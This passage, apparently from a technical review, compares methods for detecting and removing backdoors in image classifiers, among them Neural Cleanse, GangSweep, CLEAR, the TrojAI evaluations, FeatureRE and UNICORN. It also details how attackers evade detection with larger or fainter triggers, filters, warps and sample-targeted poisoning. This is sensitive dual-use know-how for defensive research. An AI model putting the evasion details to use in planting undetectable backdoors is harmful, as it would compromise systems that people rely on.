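| CIFAR-10 | – | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| YouTube Face | 32,075 | – | – |
| PubFig | 325 | – | – |
| VGG-Face | 5,000 | 2,622 | – |
| ImageNet, ten classes | – | 1,000 | – |

GangSweep used twice as many images as Neural Cleanse on both MNIST and GTSRB. It used fewer on VGG-Face, an average of one per person the model recognises. Neural Cleanse used the smallest set in the table, separating the clean and backdoored PubFig models with 325 images, about five per person.

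Zhu and colleagues have a stronger case on repair. Wang and colleagues retrained most of their models on 10% of the original training data, and used all of it for PubFig, whereas GangSweep's repairs used only validation images. But Neural Cleanse's repair procedure doesn't require images from the training set, and Qiao and colleagues used held-out test images for the same kind of retraining.

These experiments do not establish how few images would be enough, and later detectors differ in the images they need. *CLIP-Inspector* uses about 1,000 images, which do not need labels and need not show the classes the model recognises. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) needs a small set of clean images for each class, and notes that many existing detectors already use clean images.

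That paper also describes MMBD, a detector that uses no clean images. For each label, MMBD searches for an input that maximises the gap between that label's logit and the next highest. A planted trigger can widen this gap, but so can the distinctive features of an ordinary class. The 2025 method uses its clean images to learn the network's usual internal features for each class, and suppresses those features during the search. This should sharply shrink the gap for clean labels while preserving the trigger's contribution.

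### Poisoning without a trigger

Some attacks have no trigger for inversion to find. In sample-targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image, or a few images of one object, and does not need a pattern that works on other images. The simplest version adds a picture of a certain car to the training data with the label "cat". A subtler version, feature collision, slightly alters several correctly labelled pictures of cats until the model's internal activations for them resemble those for the car. After training on these pictures, the model labels the unaltered picture of the car as a cat.

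Many researchers call planting a wrong label for particular images a backdoor. Wang and colleagues classify it as a form of data poisoning, because their definition of a backdoor requires a trigger. A defender who finds no trigger cannot rule out this kind of attack.

*CLEAR*, a later paper by GangSweep's developers Zhu, Ning and colleagues, tested this directly. It used five kinds of sample-targeted attack and poisoned ten models for each combination of attack and network design. Neural Cleanse and GangSweep detected none of the poisoned models. For the suspected target labels, both methods returned perturbations like those they find in clean models.

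Zhu and colleagues argue that these attacks leave a different trace. The chosen image lies among others of its true class in feature space, so the network has to bend its decision boundary around that image, creating a small pocket that belongs to the target label. Their detector, CLEAR, searches for these pockets:

1. It takes the internal activations of five images that the model confidently assigns to one class.
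2. It adjusts these five points so that the model still assigns each of them to that class, but assigns their average to another class. A penalty keeps the points close to the average.
3. It repeats the search from different starting images and for every pair of classes. If more than half of the searches for a suspected target find a pocket, it flags the model.

CLEAR detected between 87% and 100% of poisoned models on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of car photographs. On a ten-class ImageNet subset, it detected 95% when the attacker had retrained only the last layer. When the attacker had retrained the whole network, it detected 60% for the attack that used mislabelled images and 80% for one that used correctly labelled images. Zhu and colleagues explain that retraining every layer can move the chosen image away from its original class in feature space, and CLEAR searches for it near that class.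 They report results only for poisoned models, which do not show how often CLEAR would find such pockets in a clean one.

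## How do the detection and removal results compare?

None of the three founding papers compares all the methods. Zhu and colleagues tested GangSweep against Neural Cleanse, which they ran themselves. Qiao and colleagues tested MESA only against a simplified search for a single trigger. *Isolate Trigger* later retested all three, but used the BaEraser version of MESA. The most detailed evidence on patch triggers is therefore about GangSweep and Neural Cleanse, and the teams that developed them sometimes report different figures.

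### Larger triggers

An attacker can try to evade Neural Cleanse's test for small masks by using a larger trigger. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues tested this on traffic-sign models, using a Firefox logo in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger, in four sizes. Neural Cleanse and GangSweep both flag a label if its anomaly index is above 2.

| Logo size in pixels | Share of the image | GangSweep index | Neural Cleanse index |
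|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4×4 | 1.6% | 8.66 | 2.56 |
| 8×8 | 6.3% | 5.91 | 2.21 |
| 12×12 | 14.1% | 8.47 | 1.8 |
| 16×16 | 25% | 2.55 | 1.6 |

GangSweep identified the target label at every logo size, while Neural Cleanse found it only for the two smaller logos. Zhu and colleagues say results were similar on other datasets but do not report the numbers.

The two indices measure different things, so their scores are best compared by whether each is above or below the threshold. A score of 8.66 against 2.56 doesn't mean that GangSweep was three times as certain.

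GangSweep's margin also varies a lot. Its index rises from 5.91 for the 8×8 logo to 8.47 for the 12×12 logo, then drops to 2.55 for the 16×16 logo, the largest. Another model with a 16×16 logo could plausibly score below 2, and the test covers too few models to rule this out.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2019 with white squares instead of logos. On the same traffic-sign dataset, Neural Cleanse detected squares of up to about 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image. For larger squares, the infected label's mask was about as big as the clean labels' masks. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face.

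In Zhu and colleagues' test, the largest trigger Neural Cleanse could handle covered somewhere between 6% and 14% of the image. The use of a logo as the trigger may explain part of the difference. A network can often recognise a plain white square from a piece of it, which lets the search return a small mask. A logo has several colours and less repetition, so the network may need more of it for recognition. Wang and colleagues did find that Neural Cleanse could detect squares of randomly coloured pixels, but they tested these only at the original small sizes.

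The trigger's size cannot explain everything, because Neural Cleanse scored low even on the smallest logo, with an index of 2.56. Wang and colleagues' own traffic-sign model, with a 4×4 white square as its trigger, scored above 3. The two groups used similar networks, with six convolutional layers and two dense ones, and both reached about 97% accuracy on clean images. But accuracy does not measure the size or variation of the clean labels' masks, and the outlier test depends on both.

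The results may also depend on how each group ran the search. Zhu and colleagues do not report their settings for Neural Cleanse, such as how they adjusted the weight on mask size. Guo and colleagues also got weaker results with Neural Cleanse than its developers did, finding the infected label in only 5 of 20 traffic-sign models.

### More transparent triggers

For a second test on traffic signs, Zhu and colleagues stretched the Firefox logo over the whole image and varied its transparency. The target label was 10.

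| Transparency | Neural Cleanse index | Labels Neural Cleanse flagged | GangSweep index |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0.1 | 5.47 | 10 | 8.47 |
| 0.2 | 3.06 | 10 and 11 | 6.75 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | None | 3.35 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | None | 2.10 |

Zhu and colleagues count the result at 0.2 as a failure for Neural Cleanse because it flagged a clean label as well as the target. This standard is strict, since Neural Cleanse correctly identified the model as backdoored and included the right label, and such a false alarm does little harm if the defender then repairs the model. In 2019, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 clean labels in the YouTube Face model and one in a model with a Trojan-attack backdoor. When Wang and colleagues repaired those labels as well, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

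GangSweep flagged only label 10 for all four triggers, but its index fell at every step and ended just above the threshold. An attacker who went slightly beyond 0.6 might have evaded it as well.

The transparency scale is puzzling. Zhu and colleagues say that the logo becomes more transparent as the number rises. If so, the logo at 0.1 is 90% opaque and its mask values could add up to 922, compared with at most 256 for the 16×16 logo that Neural Cleanse missed. Yet Neural Cleanse got its highest score in either test on the logo at 0.1. If the number measures opacity instead, the mask sum would rise from about 102 to 614, and a detector that relies on size should do worse at each step. The scores are not enough to decide between these readings, because a recovered mask can be much smaller than the original.

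Neural Cleanse's two lowest scores, 1.8 and 1.6, and GangSweep's 8.47 are the same in both tests. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

### Several triggers for one label

Zhu and colleagues also compared how well GangSweep and Neural Cleanse recover multiple triggers for the same target label. Both methods found a single trigger in the bottom right corner, although Neural Cleanse placed it slightly off. When the attacker used patches in both bottom corners at once, GangSweep recovered both and Neural Cleanse recovered only the one on the right. In a third model, each poisoned image carried one of the two patches, chosen at random. GangSweep again recovered both, while Neural Cleanse returned a single mask in a different part of the image.

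Neural Cleanse's result for the second model follows from its design, because keeping both patches increases the size penalty when one is enough to produce the target label. Its mask for the third model may still have been useful for detection, since a small patch that works on every image is suspicious wherever it appears. The mask is much less useful for repair, because retraining the network to ignore that patch may leave both of the attacker's patches working.

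The repair results fit this explanation. Zhu and colleagues backdoored four CIFAR-10 models. Three had triggers of one, two or four white squares, and the fourth had a square placed at random in one of the bottom corners. Retraining with GangSweep's triggers reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in all four models, while retraining with Neural Cleanse's triggers did not remove the backdoors effectively.

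Wang and colleagues had already studied a model with more triggers than any of these. They trained a traffic-sign model to respond to nine white squares, in the four corners, at the middle of the four edges and in the centre. Each had an attack success rate above 90%. A single run of Neural Cleanse found and removed only one trigger. Wang and colleagues then repeated the search on the repaired model, retraining it each time on the trigger just found. After three rounds, every trigger's success rate was below 5%. The same procedure brought all the triggers below 1% on MNIST, 5% on YouTube Face and 4% on PubFig.

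Since three rounds were enough for nine triggers, some rounds must have weakened several triggers at once. The squares had the same shape and colour, so training the network to ignore one may also make it less sensitive to the others. Nine dissimilar triggers might need more rounds.

Zhu and colleagues do not mention running Neural Cleanse for more than one round. Their comparison therefore shows that GangSweep has the advantage of finding several triggers in a single pass, but it does not show that Neural Cleanse would have failed if they had repeated it. Whether repeating it would have helped is most doubtful when the trigger appears in either corner at random, because the first recovered mask matched neither patch. Wang and colleagues did not test that kind of attack.

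### Removal by retraining

Like MESA, Neural Cleanse and GangSweep repair a model by retraining it on correctly labelled images that carry recovered triggers. Neural Cleanse used one epoch of retraining, with triggers on 20% of the images. GangSweep used three epochs and generally about as many triggered images as clean ones. Each paper reports results for its own method on three datasets that both papers use.

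| Dataset and attack | Method | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, BadNets | Neural Cleanse | 99.9% | 0.57% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, BadNets | GangSweep | 99.8% | 0.24% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | Neural Cleanse | 97.4% | 0.14% | 96.5% | 92.9% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | GangSweep | 98.9% | 0.15% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
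| VGG-Face, Trojan square | Neural Cleanse | 99.9% | 3.70% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| VGG-Face, Trojan square | GangSweep | 97.1% | 5.60% | 70.8% | 80.6% |

Neural Cleanse and GangSweep remove single-trigger backdoors about equally well when each group of developers tests its own method. On the datasets both groups used, the attack success rates after removal differ by less than two percentage points, and the largest difference favours Neural Cleanse. On the datasets only one group used, Neural Cleanse left success rates of 6.7% on YouTube Face and 6.1% on PubFig, while GangSweep left 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and 9.6% on the ImageNet subset.

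The evidence that GangSweep preserves accuracy better is weaker than it looks. Its repair raised the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 82.5% to 91.4%, compared with 83.5% for the corresponding clean model. Qiao and colleagues' network of the same design reached 95% on this dataset, so Zhu and colleagues had probably stopped training too early. The extra epochs during repair would then have raised accuracy with or without a backdoor.

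Some of the images used for repair may also have been test images. For VGG-Face and ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues retrained on their whole validation sets of 2,622 and 1,000 images, and they report test sets of the same sizes. If these are the same images, the network had already learned their correct labels, both with and without recovered triggers, which would make the repair look better on both measures.

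In the first of two controls, Wang and colleagues retrained each model on clean images alone. The attack success rate stayed above 93% in all four BadNets models, so nearly all of the backdoor removal in those models came from the recovered triggers. In the two Trojan-attack models, however, clean images alone reduced the rate to 10.9% and 0%. The VGG-Face results in the table are therefore weak evidence of how good either method's recovered triggers are. Retraining does not always remove the Trojan attack, though, since most of its effect survived in the BaEraser tests on CIFAR-10.

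For the other control, Wang and colleagues retrained on the attacker's original trigger. This reduced the attack success rate to 0% on YouTube Face and 1.4% on PubFig, compared with 6.7% and 6.1% after retraining on recovered triggers. Recovered triggers were less effective because they only resemble the original, but the difference is small for these models, in which the recovered patch was in the right place.

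### Flipped and shrunken images

Zhu and colleagues also tested repairs against an attacker who moves the trigger. On CIFAR-10, they flipped some images horizontally, which puts the trigger in the opposite corner. They shrank others by 20% and filled the border with black, which moves the trigger towards the centre.

| Images | Attack success after GangSweep repair | Attack success after Neural Cleanse repair |
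|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 0.44% | 7.8% |
| Shrunk | 1.6% | 18.8% |
| Flipped | 0.60% | 74.9% |

Accuracy on clean images was between 90% and 94% throughout and differed by less than one point between the methods.

Of all these tests, the two methods differ most on flipped images. Zhu and colleagues compare the flipping attack to planting triggers in several places, and this similarity probably explains much of the gap. Retraining on a patch in one corner does not necessarily stop the network from responding to the same patch in the other. If the trigger appeared equally often in both corners and the repair had completely fixed one of them, the attack would still succeed about half the time. The actual rate was 74.9%, which suggests that Neural Cleanse's patch matched neither corner well. Zhu and colleagues again do not mention a second round of search and repair.

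A defender might narrow the gap with less demanding precautions, such as flipping and shifting the recovered patch during retraining so that the network learns to ignore it in many positions. MESA does something similar, but Qiao and colleagues tested it only on attacks that also placed the trigger at random.

### Removing neurons and filtering inputs

Besides retraining the model with the recovered trigger, Wang and colleagues tried using the trigger for pruning, which disables the neurons that the backdoor relies on. They ranked the neurons in one layer by how much more strongly each responded to images with the recovered trigger than to clean images. They then set neurons to zero, starting from the top of the list, until the recovered trigger stopped working.

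In the traffic-sign model, disabling 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better. Disabling at most 8% of its neurons reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in all four BadNets models and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points.

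Pruning failed on the Trojan-attack model with the square trigger. Disabling 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The two triggers rely on largely different neurons, so pruning based on the recovered trigger left most of the original's neurons active. A defender who could test only the recovered trigger would have wrongly concluded that pruning had nearly succeeded.

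Wang and colleagues also used the recovered trigger to filter inputs while the model is in use. Their filter rejects an image if it strongly activates the backdoor's neurons. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered images in the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan-attack models. Filtering therefore also depends on how closely the recovered trigger matches the original. Wang and colleagues recommend retraining because it was the most reliable of the three uses of the recovered trigger.

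### Small tests and interested testers

The comparisons between GangSweep and Neural Cleanse cover four logo sizes, four transparency levels, four arrangements of white squares and three versions of the same image set. Zhu and colleagues repeated their main detection tests ten times, but repeating a search on one model does not show how results vary between models. A handful of models is enough to show a large difference, such as the one on flipped images, but too few to estimate a detector's error rate.

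The same group also developed one method and ran the other. Researchers know their own method better and spend more time tuning it, even when they try to be fair. Consistent with this, Neural Cleanse had a higher size limit and left less of the backdoor in place when its own developers ran it, although the models also differed.

Tests by other groups put Neural Cleanse between these two accounts. It worked on most of Cheng and colleagues' competition models and most of the attacks in *TrojanZoo*, but not all. The retest of GangSweep in *Isolate Trigger* supports its developers' claims mainly for the simplest case, BadNets on handwritten digits.

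### Hidden test models in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme ran a much larger evaluation and withheld the test models from the detectors' developers. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020. Several research teams built detectors, and a separate team led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the models for testing them. Reese and colleagues report that the testers produced 19,264 models over the whole programme, about half of them with backdoors.

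Each round had its own set of models. NIST published one part with labels showing which models were backdoored, so teams could develop their detectors. It kept a second part on its own servers, where it ran the teams' programs without internet access and returned only their scores and logs. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could gradually tune a detector to the hidden models. NIST therefore kept a third part in reserve to check for this overfitting.

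For the early image rounds, the testers pasted objects such as traffic signs onto photographs of streets. Many triggers were coloured polygons, placed on the object or in the background. Others were Instagram-style filters that changed the colours of the whole image. Some triggers worked on every class and others on only one, and some worked only in a certain position or colour. A model could contain as many as four triggers. To keep a trigger meant for one class from working on others, the testers also put it on images of the other classes and kept the correct labels.

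These backdoors varied much more than those in the original papers. A standard Neural Cleanse search, which looks for one patch that works on every class, would not suit many of them.

The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident errors. Teams spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities to avoid this penalty, so the programme switched to AUC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. The table gives the AUC for trigger inversion in the image-classification rounds.

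| Round | Hidden test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 216 | – | 0.86 | – |

The teams from Purdue University and the research institute SRI International scored between 0.86 and 0.93. Given random pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, a detector with a score of 0.92 rates the clean model as more likely to be backdoored in about 8% of pairs. That is accurate enough to help decide which models to inspect, but too unreliable to certify a model as safe.

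Small differences in the table are not reliable evidence that one method is better. With 288 test models, half of them backdoored, the margin of error for an AUC of 0.9 is about ±0.04. SRI's lead over Purdue in February 2021 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between these two teams and Indiana University Bloomington is too large for chance to explain.

Indiana's detector was also badly calibrated in August 2020. Its cross-entropy was 6.19, whereas a detector that gave every model a 50% chance of being backdoored would have scored 0.69. Its AUC of 0.71 means that it ranked models better than chance, so the high cross-entropy must have come from many errors made with extreme confidence.

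### What the TrojAI teams used

Reese and colleagues list the scores by team rather than by method, but they describe the inversion methods each team developed. SRI's method for image classifiers was TopoTrigger, the search that penalises masks in separate pieces. TopoTrigger measures each candidate's shape, colour, number of pieces and success rate, then feeds these measurements to a neural network trained on labelled examples of clean and backdoored models, rather than using an outlier test.

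This rule needs a collection of labelled models to train on, which most defenders do not have. NIST published about 1,000 labelled models in each of the first four image rounds, and SRI found that TopoTrigger's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in training models. Someone who downloads a single model has no such collection but can still examine that model with Neural Cleanse, GangSweep or MESA. The TrojAI scores therefore show what inversion can achieve for a defender who has many labelled models and knows roughly what kinds of model and trigger to expect.

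Neural Cleanse finishes its search for one label before it starts on the next. Purdue's K-Arm instead works on one label briefly, then chooses the next partly at random, favouring labels whose triggers are already small or are shrinking quickly. In one TrojAI model, the target label had the smallest trigger after a single round of optimisation. In another, the target label's trigger was larger than many others until the fifth round, but K-Arm kept returning to that label because the trigger was shrinking quickly. A method that discarded large candidates early would have missed it. K-Arm was also slightly more accurate than the earlier methods.

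Purdue and its partners also developed Ex-Ray, which checks whether a recovered trigger just reproduces the ordinary differences between two classes. Adding it to Neural Cleanse improved accuracy by 25%, which suggests many of Neural Cleanse's errors on these models were false alarms. Two other methods from the group, FeatureRE and UNICORN, search for triggers that a pixel mask cannot easily represent.

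The Indiana team's contribution to the inversion research was mainly theoretical. The team concluded that a backdoor's detectability depends on how far the backdoored model's behaviour departs from a clean model's. This distance increases when slight variations on the trigger also work, and when the backdoor unintentionally changes the model's behaviour on images with no trigger.

### Patches in object detection

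TrojAI also tested models that find and label several objects in one picture. A trigger might make such a model mislabel an object, misplace its outline or miss it. The search for a trigger is much larger than for a classifier because the model evaluates many possible boxes in every image.

Purdue's ODSCAN first picks the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. For each pair, it stamps a candidate patch on or near objects of one class and adjusts it to make the model report the other. It tries to change the label of every box at first, then after a few steps concentrates on the boxes responding most strongly. It also restricts the patch to polygons whose shape can change, since a trigger on a physical object usually has to be a patch.

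On 594 models from two TrojAI rounds, ODSCAN classified 94% correctly on average, compared with 61% for six detectors that Purdue had adapted from image classification. Purdue ran the competing methods itself, as Zhu and colleagues had done. But ODSCAN also had an AUC of 0.96 in August 2022 and 0.93 in February 2023 on NIST's hidden models, so the evidence for its high accuracy doesn't come only from Purdue's own tests.

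### TrojAI's verdict

Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion favourably, especially in the later rounds, which used larger models. The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model. Weight analysis is faster and worked best on small models when similar clean and backdoored ones were available for comparison. It also did well when an attacker had fine-tuned a known model, because the defender could examine what had changed. Inversion did better on models trained from scratch, which had no original to compare against.

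The report also describes the limits of inversion, which generally assumes that the trigger is consistent and makes only a small change in the network's feature space. Inversion needs careful tuning to find a meaningful pattern, and it still struggles with multiple triggers for one label and with triggers that look like ordinary features of the data. GangSweep had claimed in 2020 to solve the problem of multiple triggers, but its evidence came from only a few models.

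Reese and colleagues are less optimistic about removal. The later TrojAI rounds scored repairs by fidelity, which combines the reduction in attack success with the accuracy that remains:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

ASR is the attack success rate. On this measure of repair, Neural Cleanse's 2019 repair of the traffic-sign model scores 0.96, and lower accuracy accounts for nearly all of the shortfall from 1. GangSweep's repair of its own traffic-sign model scores 1.01 because accuracy rose. Its ImageNet repair scores 0.89 because the trigger still had an eighth of its original success rate.

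Despite these high scores, Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem. The methods they tested can weaken a backdoor, but a defender cannot be sure that none of it remains. An ordinary defender cannot use fidelity to check, because calculating it requires the attacker's original trigger, which NIST had.

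## What happens when the trigger is not a fixed patch?

Neural Cleanse, TABOR and most of their successors describe a trigger as one mask and one pattern. Many Instagram-style filters, warps and input-specific triggers do not fit that description.

### What a mask and a pattern cannot express

The mask-and-pattern formula changes a pixel's value $x$ by $m(\Delta-x)$, so it moves the value some fraction of the way towards a fixed colour. The result depends only on that pixel's previous value.

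Warping instead moves colours from one position to another. Suppose two photographs have the same grey pixel at some point, but the pixel to its left is black in the first and white in the second. A warp that shifts both pictures slightly to the right darkens the grey pixel in the first and lightens it in the second. Any given mask and pattern would change that pixel identically in both.

BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image, does not fit the formula either. With 32 levels instead of 256, a value of 100 rounds down to about 99, while 103 rounds up to about 107. The formula would need a fixed colour both below 100 and above 103.

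Some colour filters fit the formula but are too large for the decision rule. Fading every pixel a fifth of the way towards orange takes a mask value of 0.2 everywhere. On a 32×32 image the mask values add up to 205, slightly more than for an opaque 14×14 patch, which was about the largest that Neural Cleanse could detect on traffic signs. Filters that raise contrast do not fit the formula, since they darken dark pixels and lighten light ones. An input-specific trigger has no single pattern to recover.

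Detection is still possible in all these cases, because the search may find some other patch that activates the same backdoor. To see how often this happens, Cheng and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse, their own method BEAGLE, and ABS, an inversion method that first looks for suspicious neurons and has separate settings for patches and filters. For each type of trigger, they used 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

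| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS, patch setting | ABS, filter setting | BEAGLE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch, all classes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Patch, one source class | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Nashville filter | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Toaster filter | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Neural Cleanse performed close to chance on both filter triggers and only slightly better on warping triggers. In one warping model, its candidate trigger for the target label was so large that it resembled ordinary features of the target class, and the size test did not flag it. The ABS setting for filter triggers assumes that a filter combines the colour channels linearly. This is roughly true of Nashville but not of Toaster, which explains why the setting worked only on Nashville.

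### Learning the search from captured triggers

BEAGLE builds a separate search for each type of attack. It starts with about ten images that carry a trigger, captured from an attacked model, and splits each into a clean image and a trigger. It refines the two alternately, using a GAN trained on ordinary images to keep the clean image realistic. It then groups the triggers by type, works out how properties such as size and colour vary within each group, and uses that variation to set penalties for a new inversion search.

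The last step matters because two backdoors of the same type rarely share a trigger. When Cheng and colleagues stamped the extracted triggers directly onto images for other models, accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.83, even with the best threshold for each attack. The searches built from those triggers reached accuracies between 0.88 and 0.98.

BEAGLE therefore suits an analyst who has caught one attack and wants to find others like it. A defender who faces a new type of trigger has no examples to start from.

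### GangSweep and MESA

GangSweep's generator could in principle produce any of these triggers. For a warp $W$, it could learn $G(x)=W(x)-x$. But GangSweep's persistence test adds the change made for one image to others. The difference between a photograph and its warped version follows the outlines of the objects in that photograph, so adding it to another photograph does not warp that photograph. An input-specific trigger should fail the test for a similar reason, unless the generator finds some other pattern that works on many images.

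This is an inference from the design. The nearest direct evidence is GangSweep's success with Zhu and colleagues' full-image logo, but that logo was the same in every image, so this result does not show how GangSweep would perform against a warp.

MESA generates 3×3 patches, which cannot represent a warp or a filter, so it could succeed only if some small patch also activated the backdoor. Qiao and colleagues did not test whether this happens. The larger recent comparisons described below include neither method.

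### FeatureRE looks for a region in feature space

A trigger that looks different in every image may still have a consistent effect inside the network. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), a different group from Neural Cleanse's developers, built a search on this idea in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They planted six kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 models, including patches, a filter, warping and input-specific triggers, and identified the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor. Most triggered images gave these neurons similar activations, whatever else the image contained.

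FeatureRE splits the model into two parts, usually at the last convolutional layer. The first part, $A$, turns an image into internal activations, and the second, $B$, turns those activations into a label. FeatureRE then applies a mask and a pattern to the activations instead of the pixels. Suppose the mask selects two neurons and the pattern sets them to 6 and 0. If the model then returns the target label whatever values the other neurons have, those two settings define a region of feature space that belongs to the backdoor. Wang, Mei and colleagues call this region a hyperplane, although fixing several neurons gives the intersection of several hyperplanes.

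The difficulty is that activations have no natural limits. Pixel values stay within a known range and large triggers look suspicious, but an activation of 6 could be large in one network and small in another. Some combinations of activations may not correspond to any possible image. FeatureRE therefore also trains a network $F$ that alters whole images, and takes the pattern $p$ from the activations that the altered images produce:

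$$\min_{F,m}\;\ell\big(B((1-m)\odot A(x)+m\odot p),\,t\big),\qquad p=\overline{m\odot A(F(x))},$$

where the bar denotes an average over the clean images. The search has three constraints:

$$\lVert F(x)-x\rVert\le\tau_1,\qquad \operatorname{std}\big(m\odot A(F(x))\big)\le\tau_2,\qquad \lVert m\rVert\le\tau_3.$$

The first constraint keeps altered images close to the originals. The second defines the region by requiring the selected activations to be nearly the same for every altered image. The third limits how many neurons the mask can select. A warp can satisfy all three because $F$ may change different pixels in every image, as long as the effect on the selected neurons is the same.

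FeatureRE flags a label if the recovered activations make the model assign that label to more than 80% of images. Wang, Mei and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 93% across four datasets. To repair a model, they reverse the sign of the selected activations. In tests with ten clean images per class, this cut the attack success rate to 0.26% on average.

The success rate in this decision rule comes from inserting activations directly into the network. It is a weaker measure of whether the altered images themselves fool the model. A clean model might also return "airplane" if someone sets a few of its neurons to the values that airplanes produce, so FeatureRE uses constraints to rule out such cases. In later tests, the right limits for these constraints varied between models.

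### UNICORN learns how to describe the image

*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) keeps the mask and pattern but applies them to a different representation of the image. A filter that gives every photograph the same tint changes the red, green and blue values by amounts that vary from pixel to pixel. But if a file stores brightness and colour separately, the filter only replaces the colour values with fixed ones, which a mask and pattern can describe exactly.

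In general, let $\phi$ convert an image into another representation and $\phi^{-1}$ convert it back. A triggered image is then

$$\tilde x=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot\Delta\big).$$

For an ordinary patch, $\phi$ leaves the image as it is and the formula reduces to Neural Cleanse's. The defender does not know which representation suits the attack, so UNICORN trains two networks, $P$ and $Q$, to act as $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$. It adjusts them together with the mask and pattern to solve

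$$\min_{P,Q,m,\Delta,m'}\;\ell\big(f(\tilde x),\,t\big),\qquad \tilde x=Q\big((1-m)\odot P(x)+m\odot\Delta\big),$$

where $m'$ is a second mask that selects internal activations. The solution has to meet four constraints.

| Constraint | Default limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $\lVert Q(P(x))-x\rVert$ | Below 0.01 | Converting an image and converting it back should change almost nothing |
| $\lVert m\rVert$ | Below 10% of the representation | The trigger should occupy a small part of the new representation |
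| Structural similarity of $\tilde x$ and $x$ | Above 0.85 | The triggered image should still look like the original (1 means identical) |
| Loss for label $t$ with mixed activations | Below 0.5 | The trigger should work whatever else the image shows |

For the last constraint, UNICORN takes the activations selected by $m'$ from a triggered image and the rest from a different clean image. The model must still give the target label a probability of about 61% or more. Like FeatureRE, this constraint relies on the backdoor overriding the rest of the image.

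Wang, Mei and colleagues tested UNICORN against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with nine network designs. The triggers it recovered had an average attack success rate of 95.60%, the mean of the rates for four trigger families: pixel patterns (96.37%), colour filters (96.55%), warping (95.55%) and reduced colour levels (93.92%). They used one network design to compare UNICORN with the methods that search pixels.

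| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | UNICORN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch | 92.4% | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| Blended image | 90.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Faint wave pattern | 89.7% | 86.9% | 99.2% |
| Colour filters, average of three | 68.3% | 67.2% | 96.2% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 61.9% | 64.9% | 99.95% |
| Reduced colour levels (BppAttack) | 55.8% | 49.0% | 99.3% |

These are success rates on images the search had not used. Neural Cleanse normally adjusts its mask until the trigger works on more than 99% of the images available to it, but here it had only ten per class. Its patches evidently did not generalise to new images when the real trigger was a filter or a warp. The search failed in these cases, so a better decision rule would have helped little.

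Detection accuracy followed the same pattern. With 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each attack, UNICORN correctly classified 95% of the models for patches, 97.5% for a filter and 92.5% for warping. Neural Cleanse also scored 95% on patches, but 52.5% on the filter and 67.5% on warping, close to Cheng and colleagues' figures.

UNICORN needs both of its additions, the constraint on mixed activations and the learned representation. Without the constraint, the average success rate of its triggers fell from 94% to 65% on one network design. Adding the constraint alone to Neural Cleanse raised its detection accuracy only from 52.5% to 55%.

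This flexibility also lets $P$ and $Q$ learn changes that fool a clean model. UNICORN flags a label if the recovered trigger succeeds more than 90% of the time, so it depends on the four constraints to keep the success rate for clean labels below that level. In Wang, Mei and colleagues' own test, it flagged one clean model in 20, but other groups found many more false alarms.

### BTI-DBF brings back the generator

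FeatureRE and UNICORN both search one suspected label at a time. BTI-DBF, introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2024, starts without a target label. As they describe it, the method first separates the features the model uses for ordinary classification from those belonging to the backdoor. It then trains a generator to alter clean images so that the ordinary features stay the same and the backdoor features change as much as possible. If the separation is right, the altered images activate the backdoor, and the label the model returns most often for them is the target.

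Unlike GangSweep's generator, BTI-DBF's never receives a label to aim for. It depends entirely on the first step having found the right features.

That step searches for a mask $m$ over the activations of clean images $x$ with correct labels $y$:

$$\min_m\;\ell\big(B(m\odot A(x)),\,y\big)-\ell\big(B((1-m)\odot A(x)),\,y\big).$$

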